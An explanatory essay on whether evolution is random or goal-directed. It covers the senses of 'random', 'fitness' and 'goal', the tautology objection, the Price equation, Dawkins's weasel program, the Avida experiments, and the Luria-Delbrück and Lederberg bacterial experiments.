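# Is evolution random, and does it have a goal? Variation, selection, and the analogy with ideas and AI

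## Natural selection and the meanings of "random", "fittest" and "goal"

Evolution by natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because they affect survival and reproduction. Charles Darwin published the theory in 1859 in *On the Origin of Species*. It explains without invoking a designer how organisms come to have adaptations, which are features such as eyes and wings that suit them to their way of life.

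People often describe evolution either as random or as the progress of the fittest towards higher forms. Whether these descriptions conflict depends on what "random" and "fittest" mean. Both words have several meanings, and they remain ambiguous when people apply the theory to ideas or computer programs.

### Variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction

Darwin's theory rests on three conditions. The members of a population differ from one another (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in these differences (inheritance), and the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves.

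Many textbooks state the last condition more weakly, saying only that different variants reproduce at different rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, that wording misses Darwin's point about causes. It gives the example of two imaginary plant populations. In one, some plants germinate and grow faster than others, overshadow them, and so set more seed, which is natural selection. In the other, two types of plant are alike in every way that matters to reproduction, but the wind happens to drop more seeds of one type on soil full of lead, so that type leaves fewer offspring because of the soil. Only the faster growth could build up into an adaptation. Biologists separate such cases with "common garden" experiments, growing both types under the same conditions to see whether the difference remains.

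Selection means differences in survival or copying that are due to differences in traits. Whether it changes the next generation depends on inheritance. Breeders and geneticists measure the resemblance between parents and offspring by heritability, which is 1 when offspring deviate from the average as much as their parents did and 0 when the children of tall parents are no taller than anyone else's. The response to selection is R = h²S, where h² is the heritability and S is the gap between the average of the parents who breed and the average of the whole population. If the breeding parents average 2.5 units above the population mean and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation's average rises by 1 unit.

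Even extreme selection can leave a population unchanged, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a, and each organism carries two copies. Organisms with AA or aa die before they breed, so every parent is Aa. Their offspring are AA, Aa and aa in the ratio 1:2:1, half of them die, and the survivors are all Aa again. Biologists disagree over whether to call this natural selection, since some include inheritance in the definition. The encyclopedia counts it as natural selection, with selection in every generation and a response of zero.

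Variation originates in mutation, a change in the genetic sequence that a parent can pass on. The sequence is built from four chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T. A point mutation replaces one base with another, an inversion reverses a stretch of DNA, and a duplication repeats a stretch. Wagner (2012), in *The Role of Randomness in Darwinian Evolution*, compares the usual effect of mutation to that of a haphazard change to a machine, which is far more likely to break the machine than to improve it.

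Drift is change in a variant's frequency caused by chance differences in who survives and reproduces. If a population is split equally between two variants that don't affect survival or fertility, some parents will still happen to have more offspring than others, so the split may be 53 to 47 in the next generation. The generation after that starts from 53 to 47. In time one variant can reach fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it, even if it never helped its carriers. Most populations undergo drift and selection together, and selection tends to dominate when the population and the difference in fitness are both large. The plants on the leaded soil are also a case of drift, because luck put them there, not any trait.

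### Four meanings of "random"

A process may be random in the sense that nobody can predict it, as with a coin toss. Unpredictability depends partly on what the observer knows. A system that follows strict rules can still look erratic from outside, and mathematicians call this deterministic chaos.

"Random" may also mean that all possible outcomes are equally likely, an expectation that Wagner observes usually goes unspoken. If a coin lands heads in 80 per cent of tosses, most people will say it is not entirely random, even though they cannot be sure of the next toss. Mutation is not random in this sense. Changes between A and G or between C and T are about twice as frequent as all other base changes combined. Since there are two such pairs and four others, each of the two is about four times as common as each of the four. The reason is chemical. A and G have similar structures, so one turns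 into the other more easily. Neighbouring bases and chemical tags on the DNA also affect how likely a mutation is.

Biologists who call mutation random generally mean that it is random with respect to fitness, not in either of these senses. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help the organism. A cooling climate, for example, does not make an animal more likely to produce mutations for thick fur. Mutations can be random in this sense even if some kinds are more common than others or most are harmful.

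Finally, "random" can describe who survives, meaning that traits make no difference to the result. For example, lightning may kill one of two equally healthy trees. Drift is random in this sense, unlike selection, in which traits by definition affect the result.

A process can be random in one of these senses but not in another. A computer's random-number generator produces each digit equally often, yet anyone who has its starting value can predict every digit. A single point mutation is unpredictable in practice and occurs regardless of the organism's needs, but the possible mutations are far from equally likely. Selection favors some traits over others, but nobody can predict whether a snail will eat a particular fast-growing seedling. Two people may therefore agree on the facts even if one calls evolution random because mutations do not respond to need and the other calls it the opposite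 of random because survival depends on traits.

Selection acts on the phenotype, meaning the organism's actual form and workings, rather than directly on DNA, and a change that is blind at the level of DNA may have quite orderly effects on the phenotype. Wagner argues that this is so in three kinds of molecular system: networks of chemical reactions in the cell, circuits of genes that regulate one another, and protein and RNA molecules. He contends that the changes mutations cause in these systems have a structure, and that this structure makes adaptation easier. He does not make the stronger claim that variation is directed, meaning that changes are more likely to arise if they would be beneficial at the moment, and he reports that all the evidence to date points to mutations being random in their effects on fitness.

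### Three meanings of "goal"

A goal can be what somebody intends. A pigeon breeder who wants longer tail feathers has a goal in this ordinary sense, and the goal exists in the breeder's mind before any long-tailed pigeon does.

A goal can also be a represented target, meaning that part of a system stands for the end state and the system works by comparing current conditions with it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees contains such a target but has no intentions, unlike the person who set it.

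A goal can also be an end state to which a system returns after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when pushed in any direction, though nothing in the bowl represents the bottom. The population in which AA and aa organisms die behaves in the same way. If AA migrants arrive and upset the balance between the two versions of the gene, they die without breeding. Every surviving parent is Aa, so the two versions are equally common again in a single generation. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of persistence is enough to make a process goal-directed.

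A thermostat has both a represented target and persistence. Someone who resolves to learn the violin and gives up after one lesson had an intention but no persistence. A trend in one direction is not a goal under any of these meanings. A river that cuts its bed deeper every year has no intention to do so, contains no representation of a canyon, and will not necessarily resume its course if a landslide blocks it. Similarly, evidence that animals in some lineage grew larger over a million years does not by itself show that anything aimed at large animals.

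### Where "survival of the fittest" came from

Darwin adopted the phrase "survival of the fittest" because readers confused selection with intention. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had introduced it in October 1864, in an instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, as his own term for natural selection. In *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, a letter to Darwin, Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, complained that intelligent readers kept misunderstanding the theory. One reviewer had called Darwin blind for not seeing that selection needs an intelligent chooser, and the French philosopher Paul Janet had objected that it needs thought and direction. Wallace blamed the word "selection", Darwin's constant comparison with breeders, and his habit of writing about nature as if it were a person. He advised Darwin to adopt Spencer's phrase, arguing that nature "does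 not so much select special variations, as exterminate the most unfavourable ones".

Wallace also noticed that Darwin used "natural selection" to mean both the preservation of favourable variations and the change that this preservation causes. Geneticists now distinguish these as selection and the response to selection.

Darwin replied within days, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July 1866*. He praised Spencer's expression and called the criticism about the double meaning unanswerable, but he would not give up "natural selection". He thought it was already too widely used, and he objected that Spencer's phrase could not serve as a noun governing a verb. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, he compromised by working the phrase into his next book, on domesticated animals and plants, and by using both terms in the heading of the *Origin*'s chapter on natural selection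 from the fifth edition in 1869.

Readers misunderstood "fittest" too, taking it to mean the strongest, the healthiest or simply the best. In his June 1872 essay *Mr. Martineau On Evolution*, Spencer answered the theologian James Martineau, who had restated the law as the survivorship of the better. Spencer replied that the fittest are those constituted to thrive under the conditions in which they live, and that they very often survive because of what people would call inferiority. He argued that size, strength and intelligence reduce fertility, so a species that does not need them for its way of life gains by losing them. His example was parasites, many of which are simplified descendants of more elaborate animals. He added that there were more species of parasites than of all other animals together.

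Martineau had also argued that the word "evolution" implied a purpose, because it originally meant the unfolding of something already packed inside, as a plant unfolds from a seed. Spencer agreed that this was the word's history but denied that it described the process, which no one had understood when the name caught on.

The modern biological sense of "fit" is further from the everyday one because it includes reproduction as well as survival. A long-lived animal that never breeds contributes nothing to the next generation. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) gives the usual measure of fitness as the chance that a fertilised egg reaches adulthood multiplied by the expected number of offspring of an adult. An animal with a 50 per cent chance of growing up and an expected four offspring has a fitness of 2. One with a 40 per cent chance and an expected six offspring has a fitness of 2.4,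 so it is fitter even though it is more likely to die young. Advantages at different ages can also cancel out. If light moths survive twice as well as dark ones in the caterpillar stage, dark moths survive twice as well as light ones in the adult stage, and both are equally fertile, then neither colour is fitter overall.

### The charge of tautology

A well-known objection to understanding fitness in terms of reproduction is that it makes "survival of the fittest" circular. If the fittest organisms are just those that survive and leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that the survivors survive. It would then be true by definition, so no observation could count against it, and it would explain nothing.

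The standard reply appeared in a 1978 paper by the philosopher Robert Brandon and a 1979 paper by Susan Mills and John Beatty. They proposed that fitness is a propensity, a disposition like the solubility of salt. Salt in a dry jar is soluble even though it is not dissolving. Similarly, an organism's physical make-up gives it a certain tendency to survive and reproduce in a given environment, whatever later happens to it. Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins, and the other goes on to have children. If fitness were the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, the survivor would have been fitter, which is absurd because the two did not differ. On the propensity view, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky.

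In the usual version of this view, a type's fitness is the number of offspring it is expected to leave in a given environment, not the number it actually leaves. The fitter type will probably leave more offspring, but sometimes it will not. Because fitness and actual reproduction are different things, a difference in fitness can explain a difference in reproduction without circularity.

Even with this reply, the general principle is not a discovery about nature, because it is close to a truth about probability that whatever has the greater tendency to reproduce will probably reproduce more. Brandon accepted this. *Fitness and Explanation* (1988) quotes him as writing that the principle of natural selection "has no biological content" but is still the most important part of the theory. The content has to come from particular claims, for instance that fast germination raises fitness in crowded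 plots of a certain plant. A common garden experiment can test such a claim and could show that it is false.

Which number should represent the propensity is also unsettled. Sober shows that the expected number of offspring can mislead. A population of ten that each year has an even chance of tripling or dying out has an expected size of 33.75 after three years, equivalent to growth of 50 per cent a year. But that average combines a one-in-eight chance of 270 individuals with a seven-in-eight chance of none, so the sensible forecast is extinction.

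The same thing happens when two types compete. Suppose a population starts with two individuals of type A, which always have two offspring each, and two of type B, which in any generation all have one offspring or all have three, with equal chances. Both types have an expected two offspring per individual, but A will make up either four of six individuals in the next generation or four of ten. Its expected share therefore rises from 50 to about 53 per cent. When conditions vary like this from one generation to the next, Sober recommends the geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the values for n generations and taking the nth root. It is 2 for A and about 1.7 for B. When luck varies between individuals within a generation, a different correction applies, which depends on the size of the population.

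Another difficulty is how many generations to count. A mother with ten daughters and a mother with five daughters and five sons have equal numbers of offspring, but they may have different numbers of grandchildren, depending on which sex is scarce. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity view against many such problems and addresses this one by defining fitness over a specified number of generations. Byerly, in *Fitness As a Function*, makes the more basic objection that propensity accounts overlook the most important distinction: population geneticists often use "fitness" to mean the actual rate at which a type increases, whereas Darwin meant how well adapted an organism is, and the theory has to relate the two. For most purposes, the expected number of offspring or copies is an adequate measure of fitness, as long as it isn't confused with the actual number.

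### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. Let z be the value of the trait in one member of the population, and w the number of offspring or copies that this member leaves. Then:

**change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w**

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which measures whether members with a high z tend to leave many copies. It is the average of the products wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. E is the average over all the parents, and "change in z" is the average z of a parent's offspring minus the parent's z. The first term is the selection term, and the second is the transmission term.

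None of this is specific to living things. For example, one computer program might score 10 on a test and leave one copy, while another scores 20 and leaves three. The mean score is 15 and the mean number of copies is 2. The products wz are 10 and 60, which average 35, so the covariance is 35 − (2 × 15) = 5. Dividing this by the mean number of copies gives 2.5, so if the copies are exact, the mean score rises to 17.5. Averaging the four copies' scores directly gives the same result, (10 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 17.5.

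Now suppose that copying also improves every program by 4 points. The average of 1 × 4 and 3 × 4 is 8, and dividing by 2 gives a transmission term of 4. The mean rises by 6.5, to 21.5. Selection produced only 2.5 points of that gain, but someone who saw only the scores before and after might have credited it with all 6.5.

The two terms can also have opposite signs. In the population where only Aa organisms breed, let z be 1 for Aa and 0 for the others. Half of each generation is Aa at birth, so the mean of z is 0.5. The others die, which raises the mean to 1, so the selection term is +0.5. But only half the offspring of Aa parents are Aa, so the transmission term is −0.5, and the two terms sum to zero.

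The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance. It holds for any set of numbers, so it cannot by itself be used to distinguish selection from luck. In it, w is the number of copies a member actually left, not its propensity to leave copies. Suppose a coin toss had decided which of the two programs left three copies and which left one. Half the time the better program would win, and the covariance would be 5 and the "selection term" 2.5, as before, even though there was no selection. The other half of the time, the mean would fall by 2.5. We can tell whether the score made the difference only by repeating the process or knowing how the copies came about. Similarly, the transmission term shows that copies improved, but not whether they did so by blind luck or because somebody worked on them.

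### Four questions to ask of a case

"Random" and "goal" have many meanings, so asking four questions about the important parts of a process is more useful than asking whether the whole process is random or has a goal.

1. Does new variation depend on what would help? If it does, variation is directed. If it does not, it is random with respect to fitness, however uneven it may be in other ways.
2. Does success or luck decide what is kept? Usually both do, and the answer is a matter of proportion, which a single outcome seldom reveals.
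3. What sets the criterion of success, and does it stay fixed? The selection criterion is whatever determines which variants are kept, and it may be a climate, a breeder's taste or a score on a test. A criterion that shifts from year to year can reverse last year's gains.
4. Does anything represent the outcome in advance? A breeder's plan does, and so does a target stored in a machine. A dry season that kills the smaller seedlings does not, even if it kills them year after year and the plants grow steadily larger.

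## Dawkins's sentence-breeding program and cumulative selection

People who think of evolution as random often conclude that it could not have produced anything as complicated as a cell or an eye. The best-known version of this argument comes from the British astronomer Fred Hoyle, who compared the origin of life by chance to a tornado blowing through a junkyard and assembling a Boeing 747. His collaborator Wickramasinghe (1981) quoted the comparison in a letter to the London *Times* to argue that a random shuffling of molecules did not produce life. Hoyle and Wickramasinghe put the odds of getting the 2,000 proteins they thought a cell needs at 1 in a number with 40,000 zeros.

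Korthof (1999), in *A memorable misunderstanding*, traced Hoyle's aircraft story through dozens of later books and found that most writers on both sides had missed that Hoyle was talking about the first living things. They used the story against evolution in general, or defended evolution in general against it. The biologist John Maynard Smith replied that no biologist thinks complex structures arise in a single step. That is a good answer for eyes and wings, which evolved in organisms that were already reproducing, but not for the first cell, because selection cannot build on anything until something makes copies of itself. Korthof concludes that a full reply to Hoyle would require a theory of the origin of life, which nobody yet has.

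### How the program works

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins (1986) used a short computer program to show what the improbability argument leaves out. He took a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and asked how long a monkey hitting keys at random would need to type it. The line has 28 characters including spaces, and the typewriter has 27 keys (26 capital letters and a space bar). The chance of typing the line correctly in one try is therefore 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. At a billion tries a second, the expected wait is about 4 × 10²³ years, nearly thirty trillion times the age of the universe.

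The program reaches the same sentence by a different procedure:

1. It starts with a random string of 28 characters.
2. It copies the string repeatedly, with a small chance of error in the copying.
3. It compares each copy with the target sentence and finds the one that resembles it most.
4. It discards the other copies and uses the closest one as the parent of the next generation.

The string selected in the first generation is as unreadable as its parent. In Dawkins's first run, 20 of the 28 characters were correct by generation 20, and by generation 30 the string was METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, with four errors left. It reached the target in generation 43. Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. One version of the program finished in 11 seconds.

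Dawkins calls the monkey's method single-step selection because each try starts afresh. Waves that sort pebbles by size along a beach also work in a single step. They create some order, but the sorted pebbles do not produce new ones for further sorting. In cumulative selection, each round of sorting starts from the result of the previous one.

The copying errors in the program are random with respect to fitness, but the choice of which copy becomes the parent is not. This is why Dawkins describes natural selection as the opposite of random while agreeing that mutation is random.

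### Why keeping partial successes changes the arithmetic

Suppose that each copy has exactly one changed character. If 20 characters are wrong, a change improves the copy only if it falls on one of those 20 positions and inserts the right symbol out of the 26 alternatives. The chance of this is (20/28) × (1/26), or about 1 in 36. The last step is the hardest, because with one wrong character left the chance is (1/28) × (1/26), or 1 in 728. If the program keeps every improvement and discards every worse copy, the waiting times for the steps add up to about 2,900 copies on average, even when all 28 characters are wrong at the start. The monkey's chances multiply because it has to get all 28 characters right at once.

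The gap between random guessing and cumulative selection widens as the problem grows. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, analyzed the general case of a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. A player guesses every letter, learns which guesses are right, keeps those and guesses the rest again. Guessing the whole word anew each round would take about K^L rounds on average. Keeping the correct letters reduces this to roughly K log L, where log is the natural logarithm. Their more exact formula gives about 104 rounds for Dawkins's sentence. Dawkins needed fewer generations because he picked the best of many copies each time, while their player makes only one guess at the word per round.

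Wilf and Ewens intend the letters to stand for genes. With 20,000 genes and a 1 in 40 chance per round of finding a better version of each, improving the whole set takes around 400 rounds, even though the number of possible combinations has more than 32,000 digits. They justify the model by arguing that a population does not lose an improved gene for the eye when an improved gene for the liver spreads. The model simplifies evolution in some ways that make it look faster. It assumes that a better version of a gene is better regardless of which other genes are present and, as Wilf and Ewens acknowledge, it ignores the many useful mutations that disappear by chance while they are still rare.

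Sometimes the order of the steps matters too. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates this with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string is allowed on the way, four changes are enough. If every stage has to be an English word, the route is longer, such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The biological equivalent of a real word is an organism that can live and reproduce. In Arthur's worst case, only one order of steps is possible. His formula for this case gives 729 rounds for a 28-character sentence and 27 symbols, which is about seven times as many as when the order is free but still far fewer than 10⁴⁰. If there is no viable route, cumulative selection cannot reach the target.

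Copying must also be accurate enough to preserve earlier gains. Dawkins's account of the program includes no step that fixes correct letters in place, although Arthur describes one. A copy can therefore lose a correct letter, but the program then usually selects a copy that hasn't lost any. If 27 characters are correct and each has a 5 per cent chance of being miscopied, about a quarter of the copies keep all 27. If the chance is 50 per cent, fewer than one in a hundred million do, and the search is hardly better than the monkey's typing. Arthur uses the term "error threshold" for the error rate at which gains stop accumulating.

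### The stored target

Dawkins warned that the model is misleading. The program has a goal, in the sense that it contains the finished sentence from the beginning and scores every copy by how closely it matches. In nature, he wrote, the criterion is always short-term, either survival or reproductive success, and evolution has no distant target.

This also matters for the improbability argument. The program favors a string with three correct letters over one with two, though both are gibberish. A half-formed organ has to be useful at the time, or at least not so harmful that its owners die out, however much it resembles a later one. Dawkins argues that partial organs often are useful, since an animal with a very crude eye can detect the general direction in which a predator is moving. The program proves the mathematical point that blind variation can quickly reach a very improbable result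 if small steps towards it are rewarded, but it cannot support this claim about animals.

All three runs also ended with the same sentence, but only because Dawkins had stored it in the program, so their agreement doesn't show that evolution is bound to arrive at a particular result. His next model had no target. It drew branching figures controlled by nine numbers, or "genes", and each offspring differed from its parent by 1 in a single gene. But a person chose which figure to breed from, so this was artificial selection, like pigeon breeding.

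### Programs that copy themselves

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, *Nature*, 2003) reports a later experiment that tested whether a complex ability could evolve without a stored copy of the solution. It used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for space and computing time. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Mutations replaced, inserted or deleted instructions, and each new program overwrote a neighbour or its own parent. Programs that copied themselves faster therefore tended to take over.

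A program could speed itself up by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, is a logic operation. It gives a 0 if both digits are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, coordinated with other instructions, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The reward doubled with each nand operation a function required, from a twofold increase in speed for the simplest functions to 32-fold for EQU. A program got no reward for an output with even one wrong digit.

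| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions earned rewards, so they did not fail for lack of attempts. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions. EQU might still evolve occasionally without the other rewards, because fifty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent. But that is far below the 46 per cent seen when all nine functions were rewarded, which is good evidence that the simpler functions made the difference. No single simpler function was essential, because each was absent from the immediate parent of at least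 one of the 23 first EQU programs.

Lenski and colleagues had a complete record of every ancestor, so they could also check how steady the progress was. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The mutation just before EQU destroyed the ability to perform one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genome. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared, so EQU had depended on it. The same was true of a harmful mutation in two of the other 22 populations. In these cases, a program with a severe disadvantage survived by luck until the next mutation made up for the harm.

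Such rescues are probably much rarer in living things. In *Evolution* (2003), a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema point out that its mutation rate was high. A mutation that lowers fitness by a proportion s lasts for about 1/s generations. If it arises at rate μ₁, and the mutation that rescues it arises at rate μ₂, pairs arise at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s. Dividing both mutation rates by a thousand makes single mutations a thousand times rarer but pairs a million times rarer. The frequency of rescues in Avida is therefore a poor guide to their frequency in most organisms.

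### Who chose the rewards?

The obvious objection to the experiment is that the researchers set up the intermediate steps that led programs to EQU. William Dembski, Winston Ewert and Robert Marks, who argue for intelligent design, turned this into a general argument. They call the advantage of a search over blind guessing "active information". According to their theorems, an arbitrarily chosen search does no better on average than a blind one, so they argue that a search can succeed only because someone built knowledge into it. In Avida, they say, this knowledge is in the rewards for the simpler functions.

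Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had designed the experiment to succeed. They answered that the theory requires simpler functions to be useful, and that EQU never evolved when those functions went unrewarded. This reply is fair if the experiment tests whether complex functions can evolve when simpler ones are useful, and Darwin never claimed that they could evolve otherwise.

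The biologist Joe Felsenstein and Tom English answered the more general argument. *Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) disputes the conclusions drawn from the theorems, but not the theorems themselves. Their post on the evolution blog Panda's Thumb, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), restates their argument that organisms which reproduce and differ in fitness already do much better than random guessing, so a search can have plenty of active information without anyone having designed it. The theorems average over every possible way of assigning fitness to genomes, and in most of these a genome's fitness is unrelated to that of its near relatives. Selection cannot accumulate anything under those conditions, but the offspring of real organisms mostly resemble their parents in fitness.

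Avida also differs from Dawkins's program in that it rewards programs for correct output, not for resembling a target list of instructions. The evolved solutions therefore varied a good deal, and the number of instructions a program needed to perform EQU ranged from 17 to 43. In a more recent Avida study, *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) add that nobody assigns fitness in this system. Researchers choose which tasks to reward, but they can find out a program's fitness only by running it.

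The objection still has some force. The researchers chose EQU because they wanted to study it, and they set rewards that rose steadily with difficulty. Rewards in nature are not arranged this way. Removing one or two of the eight lower steps made little difference, but the experiment did not test how many could be removed before EQU became unreachable. Barton and Zuidema make the same point about living things more generally. Selection is efficient if there is a route of increasing fitness, but we cannot tell from the theory of how genes spread whether there is one. We need evidence about the particular feature. Lenski and colleagues cite several studies of this kind, including one on Antarctic fish, in which the gene for an antifreeze protein evolved from the gene for a digestive enzyme.

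## Virus-resistant bacteria and whether mutations answer a need

The programmers of Dawkins's program and Avida made copying errors occur regardless of whether they would help. Whether the same is true of mutations in living things has to be tested by experiment, and the first good test used bacteria. A virus that attacks bacteria can kill nearly all of those in a flask of broth within hours, turning the cloudy liquid clear. Hours or days later the broth often becomes cloudy again, because a few survivors have multiplied. Their descendants resist that virus, though usually not others, and many stay resistant through generations of growth without it.

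In the 1920s Félix d'Herelle, one of the discoverers of the viruses that infect bacteria, thought that the virus made the bacteria resistant. Others, including the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet, thought that a few cells had already mutated and that the virus merely killed the rest. In 1929 Burnet picked out some unusual-looking colonies before adding any virus, and they proved to be resistant. Most resistant bacteria look the same as sensitive ones, however, so nobody could identify them without exposing them to the virus. Testing a survivor's offspring didn't help either, since they would be resistant on both views. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) described a way to decide between the two views, now called the fluctuation test.

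### Two predictions about the number of survivors

Suppose that contact with the virus causes resistance, and that each bacterium has the same small chance p of surviving and passing on its immunity. A culture of N bacteria then has an average of Np survivors. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is Np(1 − p), which is almost exactly equal to the mean because p is tiny. If cultures have 16 survivors on average, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 4, and most cultures will have between 8 and 24 survivors.

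Now suppose that resistance arises by mutation while the culture is growing, before anyone adds the virus. A mutant's descendants inherit its resistance, so the number of survivors depends on when the mutation happened. A mutation ten generations before the test leaves about 1,000 resistant cells, and one in the last generation leaves one or two. Early mutations are rarer because the culture has fewer cells then. Going back one generation halves the expected number of mutations but doubles the number of descendants each one leaves, so every generation contributes the same number of resistant cells on average.

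Mutations in earlier generations contribute more to the variance, because variance depends on the square of the family size. Each generation further back has half as many mutations but families twice as large, so it contributes ½ × 2² = 2 times as much as the generation after it. Most cultures should therefore have few or no resistant cells, while an occasional culture has a huge number.

In his introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins gives an example with 64 bacteria. Twelve are resistant, eight from one family and four from another. If someone mixes the bacteria thoroughly and divides them into eight groups of eight, the groups might contain 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 resistant cells, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25. If relatives stay together, the groups contain 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

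Before adopting this plan, Salvador Luria tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, but his counts varied from day to day. According to his autobiography, which Robbins quotes, he saw the explanation at a faculty dance in February 1943, while watching a colleague lose dimes in a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. The mutation hypothesis predicted such irregular counts. Max Delbrück, a physicist by training, worked out the mathematics.

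### What the cultures contained

To check that his counting method was reliable, Luria took ten samples from a single culture and spread each on a plate coated with virus. In one trial, the samples averaged 16.7 resistant colonies with a variance of 15, as one would expect from a well-mixed liquid.

He then grew separate cultures, each from 50 to 500 bacteria, few enough that none was likely to be resistant at the start. By the time of the test each contained hundreds of millions or more. The counts from one set of 20 were 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0 and 35. The mean is 11.35, and Luria and Delbrück put the variance at 694 after allowing for sampling error, which is more than 60 times the mean. In another set of 100 cultures, 57 samples had no resistant bacteria and one had more than 500. A set of 87, in which Luria tested the whole of each culture, gave these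 results:

| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Number of cultures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2–10 | 17 |
| 11–100 | 18 |
| 101–500 | 6 |

Here the mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. A variance so far above the mean rules out the hypothesis that every bacterium had the same small chance of becoming immune on contact with the virus.

The mutation hypothesis predicted the small counts well but the large ones less well. In all but one of the experiments, the spread was even wider than predicted. For the 87 cultures, the standard deviation was 2.8 times the mean, against a predicted 1.5. Luria and Delbrück suggested that bacteria might mutate more often when they are growing fast, which would produce more early mutations and therefore more very large families. Their formula also left out the earliest mutations, which are rare but have the largest effect.

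Luria and Delbrück described shared ancestry as the simplest explanation for the clusters of resistant cells. This was a good inference, but they based it on the shape of a distribution and, unlike Burnet, had not isolated resistant bacteria before adding the virus. A sceptic could still have argued that the tubes differed in some unnoticed way that made immunity easier to acquire in some than in others.

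### Estimating the mutation rate from the empty cultures

The same kind of data gives an estimate of how often the mutation occurs. If mutations are rare and independent, and cultures have m of them on average, the proportion of cultures with none is e^(−m), so m is minus the natural logarithm of that proportion. If 11 cultures out of 20 have no resistant cell, m = −ln(0.55), or about 0.6 mutations per culture. With 10⁸ cells in each culture, that is about six mutations per billion cells. The estimate doesn't depend on how many resistant cells the other nine cultures contain, so a jackpot cannot distort it.

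Eleven of the 20 counts listed above were zero, but those cultures do not meet the conditions. Luria spread only two-fifths of each culture on a plate, so some that gave no colonies may have had resistant cells in the remainder. The cultures had also grown to 5.6 × 10⁸ cells. Luria and Delbrück instead used the set of 87 cultures, of which 29 had no resistant cells, so m = 1.10. Each of these cultures had 2.4 × 10⁸ cells, and they estimated about 3 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per bacterium per division cycle. Their other method, based on the average number of resistant cells, gave a figure about five times as high for the same cultures, because a few very large families raise the average. Mutation rates also differ between genes and between species.

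Later work found that mutations in the genes for TonA and TonB, two proteins in the bacterium's outer envelope, can make it resistant to this virus (*Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production*). This fits Luria and Delbrück's observation that the virus did not attach to resistant cells. It also makes it less surprising that an undirected mutation can help, because damaging something the virus uses is much easier than building a new defence.

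### Resistant bacteria that had never met the virus

In 1949 the geneticist Howard Newcombe tested the idea of resistant families in a simpler way. He grew films of bacteria on agar, a firm jelly, and on some plates he spread the bacteria around again just before spraying all the plates with virus. The respread plates produced far more resistant colonies. A hundred resistant relatives sitting together grow into a single colony, but each can start its own if they are scattered. If the virus had caused the resistance, moving the cells beforehand should have made no difference.

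Lederberg and Lederberg (1952), in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants*, went further and isolated resistant bacteria without exposing them or their ancestors to the virus. Joshua and Esther Lederberg used squares of velveteen, whose fibres work like a dense array of tiny inoculating needles:

1. They grew a continuous film of bacteria on a plate of plain agar.
2. They pressed the plate against the velveteen, which picked up some cells from every part of the film.
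3. They pressed the velveteen onto two or more fresh plates coated with virus, keeping the same orientation.
4. They compared the positions of the colonies that grew on the virus plates.

At least half of the resistant colonies, and often nearly all of them, appeared in the same places on successive plates. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, the colonies would have appeared in different places each time.

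The Lederbergs also used the matching positions to decide where to look on the original plate, which had never had virus on it. They took bacteria from one of those places, grew them in fresh broth and repeated the procedure. Each round raised the proportion of resistant cells about a hundredfold, so four rounds could raise it by a factor of up to 100 million. Resistant cells were very rare at first, but after about four rounds they were common enough for the Lederbergs to pick out pure resistant colonies. They did this twice and grew both strains for about 100 more generations without the virus. All 886 colonies they then tested from one strain and all 447 from the other were resistant.

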